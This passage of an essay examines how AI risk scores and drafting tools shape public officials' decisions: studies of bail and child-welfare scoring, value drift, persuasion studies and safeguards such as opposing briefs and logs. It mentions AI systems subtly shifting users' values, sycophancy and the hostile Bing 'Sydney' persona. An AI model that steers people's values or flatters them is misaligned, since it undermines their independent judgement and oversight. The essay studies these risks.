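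Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) measured influence more directly in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, using the randomised trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated a Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person, which scored the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent one. They gave the judge the scores and a recommendation only in even-numbered cases, which made the selection effectively random.

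In the first year's data, the judge released people on a signed promise to return, without cash bail, in 705 of 943 cases (about 75%) without the assessment and 705 of 948 (about 74%) with it. The assessment may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. They also looked only at bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, notes that the judge could impose other conditions, such as drug testing or orders to stay away from someone, so the assessment might have influenced decisions in ways the bail figures don't show.

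The trial did not record the judge's reasons, but it does show that the tool's recommendation depends on a value judgement. Imai and colleagues found that the tool's advice might be too severe unless a new crime or a missed hearing is considered sufficiently bad compared with an unnecessarily harsh decision. Reviewers can't say whether the advice is correct until someone has decided how to weigh these outcomes.

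### Caseworkers with a faulty score

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a technical fault in a scoring tool used by a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, hotline staff have seen a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, although staff could still close them with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the fault had fed wrong information into some of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated those scores and compared the correct ones with those staff had seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

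Hotline staff responded to the tool but also used their own judgement. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45% of all reports, but they investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports, up from 58%. When the tool displayed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that the hotline staff were right to investigate.

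Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. Below the top scores, overestimates made little visible difference to their decisions. Many of the errors were small, and staff may have reached their own view of the family without realising the score was wrong.

This study compares decisions with the score that the tool should have shown, so it can show whether staff recovered the right estimate of risk. How much risk justifies sending a social worker to a family's home is a value judgement, and this comparison can't settle it.

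*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question because it uses transcripts of what caseworkers said. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams met to discuss reports of maltreatment and decide which to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. These teams were told to look at the score only after their first discussion. The researchers analysed 41 recorded meetings covering 207 reports.

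Caseworkers welcomed very high or very low scores that agreed with their view and dismissed scores in the middle, which one caseworker called "useless". When an extreme score contradicted them, they usually explained why the tool must be wrong, and they changed only two decisions. Both times the score was high (16 and 20), and the team switched from closing the report to acting on it. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but results from the larger trial also suggested that scores made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. They may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about opening an unnecessary investigation.

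Some of their reasons for rejecting a score concerned facts. The tool used past records but not the current report, so the score couldn't reflect a new injury or a recent divorce. Other reasons concerned what a family owes a child, which more accurate data would not settle. In one case with a score of 19, a caseworker argued against investigating because the boy was not malnourished and had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces".

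The display may have mattered too. It showed the probability behind each score, but the teams discussed only the score. A score of 20, the highest possible, sounds alarming, yet about two-thirds of children with that score would not be removed from home within two years. A team that had discussed the 35% probability instead might have weighed the risk differently.

The study covers one county soon after it began using the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that people always defer to a number. These teams had already formed a view when they saw the number, and they had the report to support it.

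### When there is nothing to reject

All these reviewers had another source of information. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had heard the call and could open the county's records, including the data that the faulty scores had got wrong. The judge in Dane County had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer. The main alternatives were also obvious without the tool, since a judge knows that she can release someone and a caseworker knows that she can investigate or close a report. (Even so, when ICE removed "release" from its software's recommendations, officers overrode the advice to detain only slightly more often than before.)

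An official with a policy brief is in a weaker position. If the brief recommends the taller barrier, she can question the cost and choose another option on the list, but she won't find upstream storage there if the brief left it out. Similarly, she can act on the rescue crews' warning or dismiss it only if somebody has told her about it.

Suppose that out of 100 briefs, 20 recommend the wrong option from a complete list, and another 20 leave out the best option. An official who catches 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations but has no other source of options will still make 22 poor decisions. If she catches all 20, she will still make 20 poor decisions. Better training or clearer explanations of the recommendations can't reduce that number, because they don't supply the missing options.

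How often an official disagrees with an AI system's recommendations doesn't show whether the system has left options out of her briefs. Green notes that some European guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. An official who rejects a third of the recommendations would look independent by that standard, even if every brief had left out the same kind of option.

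Reviewers can sometimes notice what is missing from a system's output when they have something else to compare it with. The caseworkers in Colorado had just read the report, so they could name facts that the score had ignored. An official who has worked on floods for years might ask why nobody has mentioned upstream storage. The Allegheny staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after the tool is introduced would do as well.

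## How small shifts add up over time

Staff who join after an agency adopts an AI tool will learn the job from the tool's output and from decisions that colleagues made with its help. An influence too small to matter in any one decision could then grow into value drift.

### From one decision to the next

Governments try to treat similar cases alike, so each decision becomes a reason to decide later ones the same way. Suppose the flood official builds the 70-centimetre barrier because her brief left out upstream storage. Two years later, an AI system drafting a brief for another river retrieves her decision and describes barriers as the department's established approach. A colleague who prefers storage now has to justify departing from precedent. The official's values never changed, but her successors may treat her decision as evidence of what the department cares about and adjust their priorities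 to match.

Officials can also pick up standard reasons from text written by AI. In *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, Bate and Lloyd argue that generative AI now writes the texts that organisations use to explain themselves, and so can change what counts as a good reason. In one of their examples, a policy team asks for a balanced justification of a contested decision, and the polished result makes the trade-offs harder to see. An official who reads fifty such justifications may start to think in the categories they use. She might file families who refuse to leave a flood plain under "acceptance risk" before considering whether they are right. Bate and Lloyd support their argument with everyday examples but give no data on how often this happens.

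Drift in one office matters less if other offices drift in other directions. Suppose 100 local flood offices each give residents' homes a weight that typically differs from the public's by 10 points, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, the typical error in the average is only 1 point. If the errors of any two offices have a correlation of ρ, it is

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/100)

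which comes to about 7 points when ρ is 0.5. Relying on the same model could create that correlation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call the result a "monoculture of advice" and compare it with research by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in which a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even though it makes each decision-maker more accurate. They don't think it is inevitable, since varied prompts, different models and plain distrust of AI would all weaken it.

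Drift is also harder to notice when governments use the same model. Crenson could see that clean-air rules were missing from Gary's agenda by comparing it with neighbouring East Chicago, which had adopted some. If both cities had used the same system to draw up their options, the rules might have been missing from both, and the comparison would not have revealed the gap.

The models also change, because developers train new ones on text and ratings that earlier ones influenced. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the material ended up in later models' training data. Even Llama 3.1, a model from another company, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

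Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that filtering AI-written text out of training data doesn't help if people's own words and choices already reflect the models they use. Researchers have found vocabulary associated with language models even in podcast speech. User ratings can have the same problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because the user had handed a moral decision over to the model. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer who trained on such ratings could be rewarding them.

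### A simple model of drift

Some invented numbers show how these routes could add up. Suppose a flood department divides its concern between keeping residents in their homes, with a weight w of 0.70, and saving public money, with the remaining 0.30. The AI system's briefs imply a weight m of only 0.40 for homes. In each round of decisions, the department moves a fraction a of the remaining distance towards the system's value:

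new w = w + a(m − w)

When a = 0.05, the first round lowers w from 0.70 to 0.685, which nobody would notice. After 10 rounds, w is about 0.58, and after 50 it is about 0.42.

Now add a pull in the other direction. In each round, something outside the system, such as a law, a minister's public commitment or evidence from residents, moves the department a fraction b of the way back towards an independently held value v of 0.70. The weight then settles at

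(a × m + b × v) / (a + b)

which is 0.55 if b is 0.05 and 0.625 if b is 0.15. Even a pull three times as strong as the system's influence doesn't restore the original weight, but it does stop the drift.

This works only if people formed the outside value, v, without using the same system. The last row of the table shows what happens if the minister and the residents also rely on AI summaries, so that v moves 2% of the way towards the department's current weight in each round.

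| | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull back | 0.580 | 0.423 | 0.400 |
| Weak pull (b = 0.05) | 0.602 | 0.551 | 0.550 |
| Strong pull (b = 0.15) | 0.633 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Strong pull, but v also moves | 0.630 | 0.587 | 0.400 |

After 10 rounds the last two rows are almost identical, so the department could not tell from early results whether its safeguard was independent. The moving safeguard only delays the drift, and the weight ends up at the system's value.

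The model is only an illustration. Real officials might resist more once they noticed a pattern, and a software update could suddenly change m. Nobody has measured a or b in a government department, so we have to rely on less direct evidence.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between people and AI models could leave a population holding the same beliefs, with the alternatives marginalised or gone. In their mathematical model, an AI system and a group of users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own observations and tells the system her overall view. The system combines everyone's views and sends the result back. Users treat this result as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said earlier. They become more confident and report their more confident views to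 the system, and so count the same evidence again.

Let λ₁ be how far the system trusts each user and λ₂ how far each user trusts the system, where 1 means trusting another's view as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

A group of 100 users meets the condition if both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that very large groups don't automatically meet it, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

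The theorem doesn't give the size of the error. It also concerns quantities that have a true value, such as next century's sea level, so in the flood brief it applies to the estimates, p. There may be no true weight for homes against public money, and the theorem extends to such weights only by analogy.

To see how the loop might work with opinions, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, they consulted an "authority" that summed up the whole group's opinions. On all four questions, opinions became less varied and gathered near one end of the scale. But the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. The simulation therefore shows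 that such a loop can produce agreement on an extreme view, but it provides little evidence about how officials would behave.

Qiu and colleagues studied almost 840,000 conversations that real people had with GPT models on a public website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend also turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts if each update feeds users' earlier beliefs back to them. Among the most active 1% of users, updates seemed to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

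Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't certain what caused the drops. Their measure also captures what people typed about, and a user who stops asking about religion and asks only about tax may still have the same values.

Sharma and colleagues looked more directly for signs that people were giving up their own value judgements. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Users systematically left moral judgements to the model in roughly one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. They found no conversation in which a user had clearly made a value judgement at odds with their own values. Milder and severe problems combined seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though changes in who gave feedback could explain the increase.

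These results are mildly reassuring about single conversations, although two of the four researchers work for Claude's developer. They don't rule out drift, because a change spread over hundreds of conversations might not be visible in any one of them.

### How long a change of mind lasts

Small shifts can add up only if each one partly lasts until the next. Most experiments can't show whether shifts last, because researchers question people immediately after their conversation with the AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that longer follow-ups were rare.

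The longest follow-up so far is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports experiments that set AI systems against champion debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months after they had discussed a political issue. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A larger share remained after a shorter period in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), where between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect was still present after a month.

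An official who uses a drafting tool has many conversations, so fading doesn't rule out accumulation. Suppose one conversation a month moves her by 10 points in the same direction, and 40% of the shift survives to the next month. If the effects simply add up, the total approaches

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

With weekly or daily conversations, each shift would have less time to fade before the next one, and the total would be larger. This assumes that the tenth conversation moves her as much as the first, which these studies did not test. It might move her less, because she may already have heard the arguments.

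Two experiments suggest that changes in moral judgement fade more slowly, at least at first. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a duty not to harm anyone, and the other argued for whatever produced the best overall outcome. After 124 people had each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the versions, their judgements had moved towards that version's principles. Two weeks later, without the AI, the two groups still differed. The gap in their reliance on rules had shrunk from 0.90 to 0.53 on the *d* scale used for framing effects, and the gap in their reliance on outcomes from 0.98 to 0.73. However, participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered particular arguments without changing their general principles.

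A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues is more relevant to government. In it, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas, either after discussing them with one of the two versions or, in a control group, without any AI. They all then rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and restrictions on gun ownership. Neither version tried to win support for any policy, but the one that argued from rules made people rely more on rules, which was associated with less support for nearly all the policies. The researchers think people who worry more about breaking moral rules become more reluctant to endorse any change. The version that argued from outcomes had no such effect. An AI system could therefore influence decisions on flooding through conversations about something else, though the researchers measured the policy views only once, immediately afterwards.

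In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts they had rated mildly and a more lenient view of acts they had condemned. Their ratings moved in the intended direction and had not moved back two weeks later. The participants found this chatbot no more persuasive than one that had chatted about neutral subjects. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is a weakness in the design because extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the sample was small, and they call for studies lasting months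 or years.

AI may be no better than other methods at producing lasting change. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a conversation with an AI tutor corrected false beliefs better than a textbook at first, but its advantage had shrunk two months later.

Evidence on professionals is even thinner. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some patients had access to a chatbot until their medical visit ended. The chatbot did not lastingly change how physicians practised, and patients without it received the same care as before. But when the patients who had used it returned three to six months later, their diagnostic tests still differed from those of other patients. They may have kept using other AI tools, or using the chatbot once may have changed what they asked for. Because the physicians had not consulted the chatbot, the experiment provides little evidence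 about officials who draft with AI every day.

No published study appears to have measured how officials weigh competing aims before they start using an AI system and again months or years later. The ICE records cover several years, but they contain only decisions, and new enforcement priorities alone could have changed those. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say there is almost no research on how repeated delegation affects people's ability to deliberate for themselves. The experiments show that AI can shift people's values for weeks, but it is unknown whether this happens in government, or how far it goes.

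### When institutions need people less

In the simple model, the outcome depends as much on the pull back as on the system's influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken that pull. In their view, governments serve their citizens partly because voters can remove them, and partly because they depend on workers who pay taxes, soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and officials who use discretion in applying the law. If AI systems take over most of this work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, even if elections continue. Politicians could still make the decisions while relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

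Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. Even if every AI system followed its instructions correctly and none sought power, the government as a whole could still move away from what people want.

Their main historical comparison is with *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. Citizens who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep powerful groups loyal. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although it already had strong institutions and kept taxing its people.

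The argument is conceptual, and its most extreme outcomes, in which people lose all control of the state, require AI to be able to replace them in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all depend on uninterrupted technological progress. Sharma and colleagues suggest the process could begin much earlier. If teams of people and AI systems outperform people working alone, but the teams' work reflects slightly different values, competition would spread those values before AI had replaced anyone. Similarly, a department that halves its policy team because AI can draft the briefs may lose the person who would have asked about upstream storage.

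### Drift or moral learning

The tools of government have long changed its values. In the United States, the Flood Control Act of 1936 required the benefits of federal flood projects to exceed their costs, which favoured benefits that engineers could price, such as protected property, over people's ties to a place. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno compare AI with the printing press, which influenced what people thought and therefore what was worth printing. They argue that AI's influence is faster and harder to see because it happens in private conversations. AI's influence is also less accountable than the 1936 rule, which Congress debated and passed and critics could read. No legislature chose how much weight a drafting model implicitly gives to residents' homes.

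Existing institutions can counteract these shifts. A new government can announce different priorities and change a department's weights within weeks. But voters see the barriers that get built, not the weights behind them, so they may never learn that there is something to correct. Courts usually ask whether a decision was lawful and had adequate reasons, and a decision will pass that test every time if the official's weight on homes has only fallen from 0.70 to 0.685. Rival models help if they shift judgements in different directions, though the studies of policy ideas found that different companies' models tend to suggest similar solutions.

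Some of the change may be an improvement. Past officials ignored people whose interests they ought to have considered, and an AI system that keeps mentioning tenants or future residents could lead a department to take them seriously. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, guided reflection with an AI system increased participants' intellectual humility, and the effect was just as large 14 days later. Few people would call that drift, so we can't judge whether a change is good or bad by how long it lasts.

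A better sign is whether the change depends on which system people used. Officials who are learning about the value of a home should move towards similar views whichever model they use, because they are considering the same reasons, while those who are drifting should move towards their own model's views. Lyu and colleagues saw the second pattern when they randomly assigned people to opposing versions, and Teng and colleagues moved the same people towards strictness on some acts and leniency on others. Participants in both studies may still have learned something, since each side may have raised a fair point, but people who by chance hear only one side's points have not yet weighed them against the other's.

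Another sign that an official has learned something is that her new priorities last after she reads a good case for the old ones. For example, an official who has learned to care more about displacement should still do so after reading an equally careful brief that stresses cost. If her priorities change to match whichever brief she read last, she has not learned anything about what homes are worth.

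Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Officials could all be moving towards a slant that every model shares. To detect that, researchers would need to compare officials with people who considered the same questions without AI, and such people will be harder to find as more of the public uses AI.

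## Ways to protect the judgement

An official can easily record a view formed without AI by writing down her own before she opens the tool. If she notes her aims, she might later see that a brief has changed her mind. But she won't learn from her note about rescue crews she has never heard of, so she needs different safeguards against other faults.

| Fault | Safeguards that address it |
|---|---|
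| Missing evidence | Links to sources, and checks that start from the sources |
| Missing options | A first list made without AI, a list of rejected options, a citizen panel that can add its own |
| Slanted wording or emphasis | Several wordings, opposing briefs |
| A model's own slant | Comparison with other models, experts or citizen panels |
| Sycophancy | The same question asked from opposite points of view |
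| A shift in weights | Weights recorded in advance, a swap test |
| A tool that changes without notice | Public approval, a published log of changes |

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Before consulting the system, officials can write down their aims, a rough weight for each, the options they can already think of and how sure they are. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a strict version for accountants, in which the software would hide the language model's answer until the accountant had recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a level of confidence. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or merely make accountants stick to a wrong first answer.

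Researchers call such steps *cognitive forcing* because they interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on 199 people online, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them.

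| When the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

On meals the AI got wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people did much better with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a short wait. Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, forcing made no difference to average performance. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so officials may avoid such tools if they have a choice.

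A first judgement can also be better than the final one. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged defendants in three cases from witness testimony, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the last case. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave the verdict that the testimony supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their verdict. Only 43% were correct after this step, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Few people accepted the wrong assessment outright, but almost half of all participants instead chose a "medium" probability of guilt.

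This suggests that an office should keep an official's first judgement on file and ask the official to explain any change to it. Hiding the AI's answer permanently would not be a good remedy, because when the AI was right, 63% of those who had seen its assessments judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not.

Experts who decide before seeing an AI's advice may give it too little weight. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists examining X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's rarely revised it, and they agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Deciding first took no extra time, but the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who decided first lost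 some of the benefit of its advice.

Deadlines can weaken this independence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, a statistical model assigned a weight of 0.57 to the experts' own first estimates and 0.41 to the AI's advice. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

These tasks all had correct answers, but value judgements may not. A radiologist who ignores a better estimate is making a mistake, but an official can read a better flood forecast and still care as much about displaced families without making one. She should therefore record her estimates separately from the weight she gives each concern, so that she can update the estimates as soon as better evidence arrives and change the weights only for a reason she is willing to write down.

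An official should also note what she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people withheld judgement less often when they had AI advice, and that higher stakes did not significantly change this. Without a note, an official who was undecided about the value of a home might forget that she had been undecided.

### What the brief should contain

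The brief itself needs to be complete, because writing down a first view can't make up for missing information. It should describe the main effects in more than one wording, give the strongest case for each option, list rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them, and link each claim to its source.

Caputo proposes a legal duty for US agencies that use AI systems to explain their proposals to the public. Agencies would have to present credible alternatives and the strongest arguments for them, and an independent body would check a sample of the outputs. Anyone who found a breach could sue to reverse the decision. The same duty could apply to AI outputs that ministers read, though the proposal is untested.

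An official who reads the same options described in two different ways can see whether her choice depends on the wording, which a general warning about bias can't show her. Giving her the strongest case for each option limits selective emphasis, provided that a supporter of that option checks the case before she reads it.

A list of rejected options would show staff that the flood system had rejected upstream storage, but it wouldn't help them notice an option the system never generated. Links to sources don't reveal omissions either, so staff also have to start by reading some of the sources themselves. They could read a random sample of consultation responses, plus every response from people whose work an option would directly affect, such as the rescue crews.

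These safeguards make briefs longer. If two pages become ten, a busy official may read only the summary, and whoever writes it again controls how the choice is framed. An office could reserve the full set of safeguards for close decisions. If one option comes out best under every set of weights the official considers reasonable, different wordings are unlikely to matter much, although a missing option still could.

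### Several systems and opposing briefs

Asking more than one model may help reveal a slant, but adding more models doesn't always improve judgement. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

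The researchers had chosen advisers that were each right 70% of the time but differed from case to case. If three such advisers make their errors independently, the majority is right with a probability of

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

If three AI models are each right 70% of the time and always make the same errors, their majority is also right only 70% of the time, yet their agreement looks as convincing as agreement among independent models. Different companies' models tend to suggest similar policies, so an official who consults three of them may gain more confidence than accuracy. Even independent models can't settle a question of values by voting.

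Opposing briefs are better suited to value judgements. The office gives two systems, or two separate sessions of one system, the same facts and asks each to argue for a different option at the same length. Each can then point out what the other played down. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the experiments on competing frames. Hearing both sides helped people apply their own principles, but the stronger or more recent argument could still dominate. Officials who share a decision should therefore read the briefs in different orders.

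Two opposing briefs can still leave out a third option. A brief for a tall flood barrier and a brief for a lower one might both omit upstream storage. Someone should therefore have the job of arguing that both briefs are wrong, preferably without using AI, in case the models tend to leave out the same options.

### Records that somebody else can check

An official under pressure may skip these steps unless a colleague can see whether she took them. Helming and Marsh set out a procedure for this in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines they wrote for AlgorithmWatch in June 2026 after the organisation tested how chatbots respond to officials.

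The first step is to decide whether a use is in scope. It is if the chatbot could affect any of the following:

- the goal
- whose interests count most
- the account of causes and effects
- the options and trade-offs
- the justification for a recommendation

Copying data from documents into a table would normally be out of scope, although someone must still check that the data is accurate. If an official is unsure, the use is probably in scope. This test is wider than the usual legal ones because it depends on how a chatbot could influence a decision rather than on who signs it.

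For any use in scope, the office names one owner and a separate checker, who can send the work back. The owner challenges the chatbot's answers and keeps a short record of what it contributed, what she accepted or doubted, and which other framings she considered. Teams periodically compare samples to look for repeated omissions. If several colleagues get similar answers from chatbots, Helming and Marsh want them to treat the similarity as "shared influence", not consensus.

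In an invented example of the procedure, a transport official named Alex has to advise a minister on traffic congestion. Before using a chatbot, he lists the people affected, their interests and the likely trade-offs, and he marks anything he adds afterwards. The chatbot recommends congestion charging as the most efficient option when he asks for the best approach, but public transport when he asks how to limit costs for low-income commuters. His manager still thinks the chatbot had too much influence on the shortlist, so she decides to ask outside experts for their own proposals before showing them Alex's.

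The guidelines include no trial of whether keeping a record works, and a record can become another form that people fill in without thinking. A full log of prompts is harder to fake. It should also include the model's version, any standing instructions and the answers, so that an outsider can ask the same question from the opposite point of view. But a log doesn't show what the official thought, and publishing all of it could discourage ministers from exploring unpopular ideas. An independent auditor could see the logs first, with publication after the decision.

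### Public approval and notice of changes

These records help control a tool that an agency already uses. Green wants agencies to justify a tool before adopting it. His proposal, *institutional oversight*, has two stages.

In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the tool is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the agency would consider how far the decision depends on human discretion and how trustworthy the tool is. Green thinks algorithms may suit pure prediction, but that where officials must balance a prediction against other aims, people should decide alone unless evidence shows that the tool improves their decisions. Researchers would test the tool first with members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use it. Monitoring would continue after adoption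 and cover whether the tool weakens officials' sense of moral responsibility.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. For local governments, Green uses as a model a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report and get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the *notice-and-comment* process, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how it has responded.

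Green's approach makes leaders answer for choosing a tool, instead of leaving the blame with the official who used it. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which one department may use for hundreds of purposes. The approach also requires evidence that the tool "improves" decisions, and people who disagree about values will disagree about what counts as an improvement.

Approval can also become out of date when the tool changes. Caputo proposes a public file on each system, including a log of its changes. If a change was "material", meaning that it significantly affected outcomes, the factors behind them or the people affected, the agency would also have to update the file, give notice and explain the expected effects. ICE's removal of "release" from its tool's recommendations would probably have qualified, and the public could have debated it before thousands of officers and supervisors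 put it into practice. A gradual change in how a drafting model describes options would be harder to catch, because most agencies don't measure it.

More procedure has drawbacks, as Caputo himself emphasises. He describes a revision of the US standard for fine-particle air pollution that took three years to change one number and involved 700,000 comments. If a city takes a year to approve a drafting tool, it may go without a useful one, or its staff may use private accounts that nobody can check.

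### Citizens who set the question

Public approval gives citizens a say over the tool but not over the values in its briefs. Frazier and Reddie propose comparing those values with the public's. In their test, *public reasoning fidelity*, a panel of citizens and several AI models receive the same facts and competing arguments about a hypothetical case. Organisers draw the panel by lot so that it reflects the relevant population, and they keep the cases secret until the test so that companies can't train for them. A committee then compares the models' decisions and reasons with the panel's. The model closest to the panel would get a significant preference in government purchasing for that kind of work.

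Frazier and Reddie raise several objections to their own idea. The test rewards similarity to the public even when the public is wrong. Once a score affects purchasing, companies will try to raise it by any means. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. Choosing models for their similarity to the public could also make policy proposals too uniform. Where the public is deeply divided, Frazier and Reddie would instead test whether a model represents each side fairly.

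Their most important concession is that on technical subjects such as bank regulation, the score may reflect the committee's framing as much as the public's reasoning, because experts on the committee would prepare the facts and arguments. The committee would then be setting the agenda, just as an AI system can. A panel can correct this only if it has the power to change the question, call its own witnesses and add options.

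Lay people have worked through difficult policy in citizens' assemblies. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that people who deliberate learn more about the subject and revise their views in response to evidence. But assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members, and organisers must pay for sampling, trained facilitators, venues and members' time. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help more people take part, for example by summarising thousands of contributions, but they warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. A panel that relies on such summaries would be a poor check on a government that uses the same models. Given the cost, a city could ask a panel to set priorities for a whole class of decisions every few years, and call another only for a major choice.

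### A city chooses between safety, cost and access

Suppose a city uses these safeguards together. It expects 40 serious injuries on its main shopping road over the next ten years. Before using AI, the transport official writes down three aims: preventing injuries, saving money and keeping the road accessible. She would spend up to £500,000 to prevent a serious injury. She is less sure about access, and would spend between £5,000 and £10,000 to spare one resident a much longer journey. Her first options are speed cameras and safer junctions.

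She asks an AI system for more options, so its use is in scope, and a colleague from another team agrees to check the record. The system adds a third option, closing the road to through traffic, and recommends it in a brief that opens with the injuries. If r is the value she puts on one resident's access, in thousands of pounds, the total value of an option in millions of pounds is

0.5 × injuries prevented − cost − r × thousands of residents affected

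| Option | Injuries prevented | Cost (£m) | Residents affected | Value if r = 5 | Value if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Safer junctions | 20 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Closure | 30 | 4 | 1,000 | 6 | 1 |
| Closure with permits | 28 | 5 | 200 | 8 | 7 |

The brief does not yet include the last row. Of the first three options, closure is best if she values access at less than £8,000 per resident, and cameras are best above that. Her own range spans £8,000, so the brief's wording could determine which option she chooses. She therefore asks for opposing briefs, and reads in the one against closure that many affected residents are disabled or depend on carers who drive.

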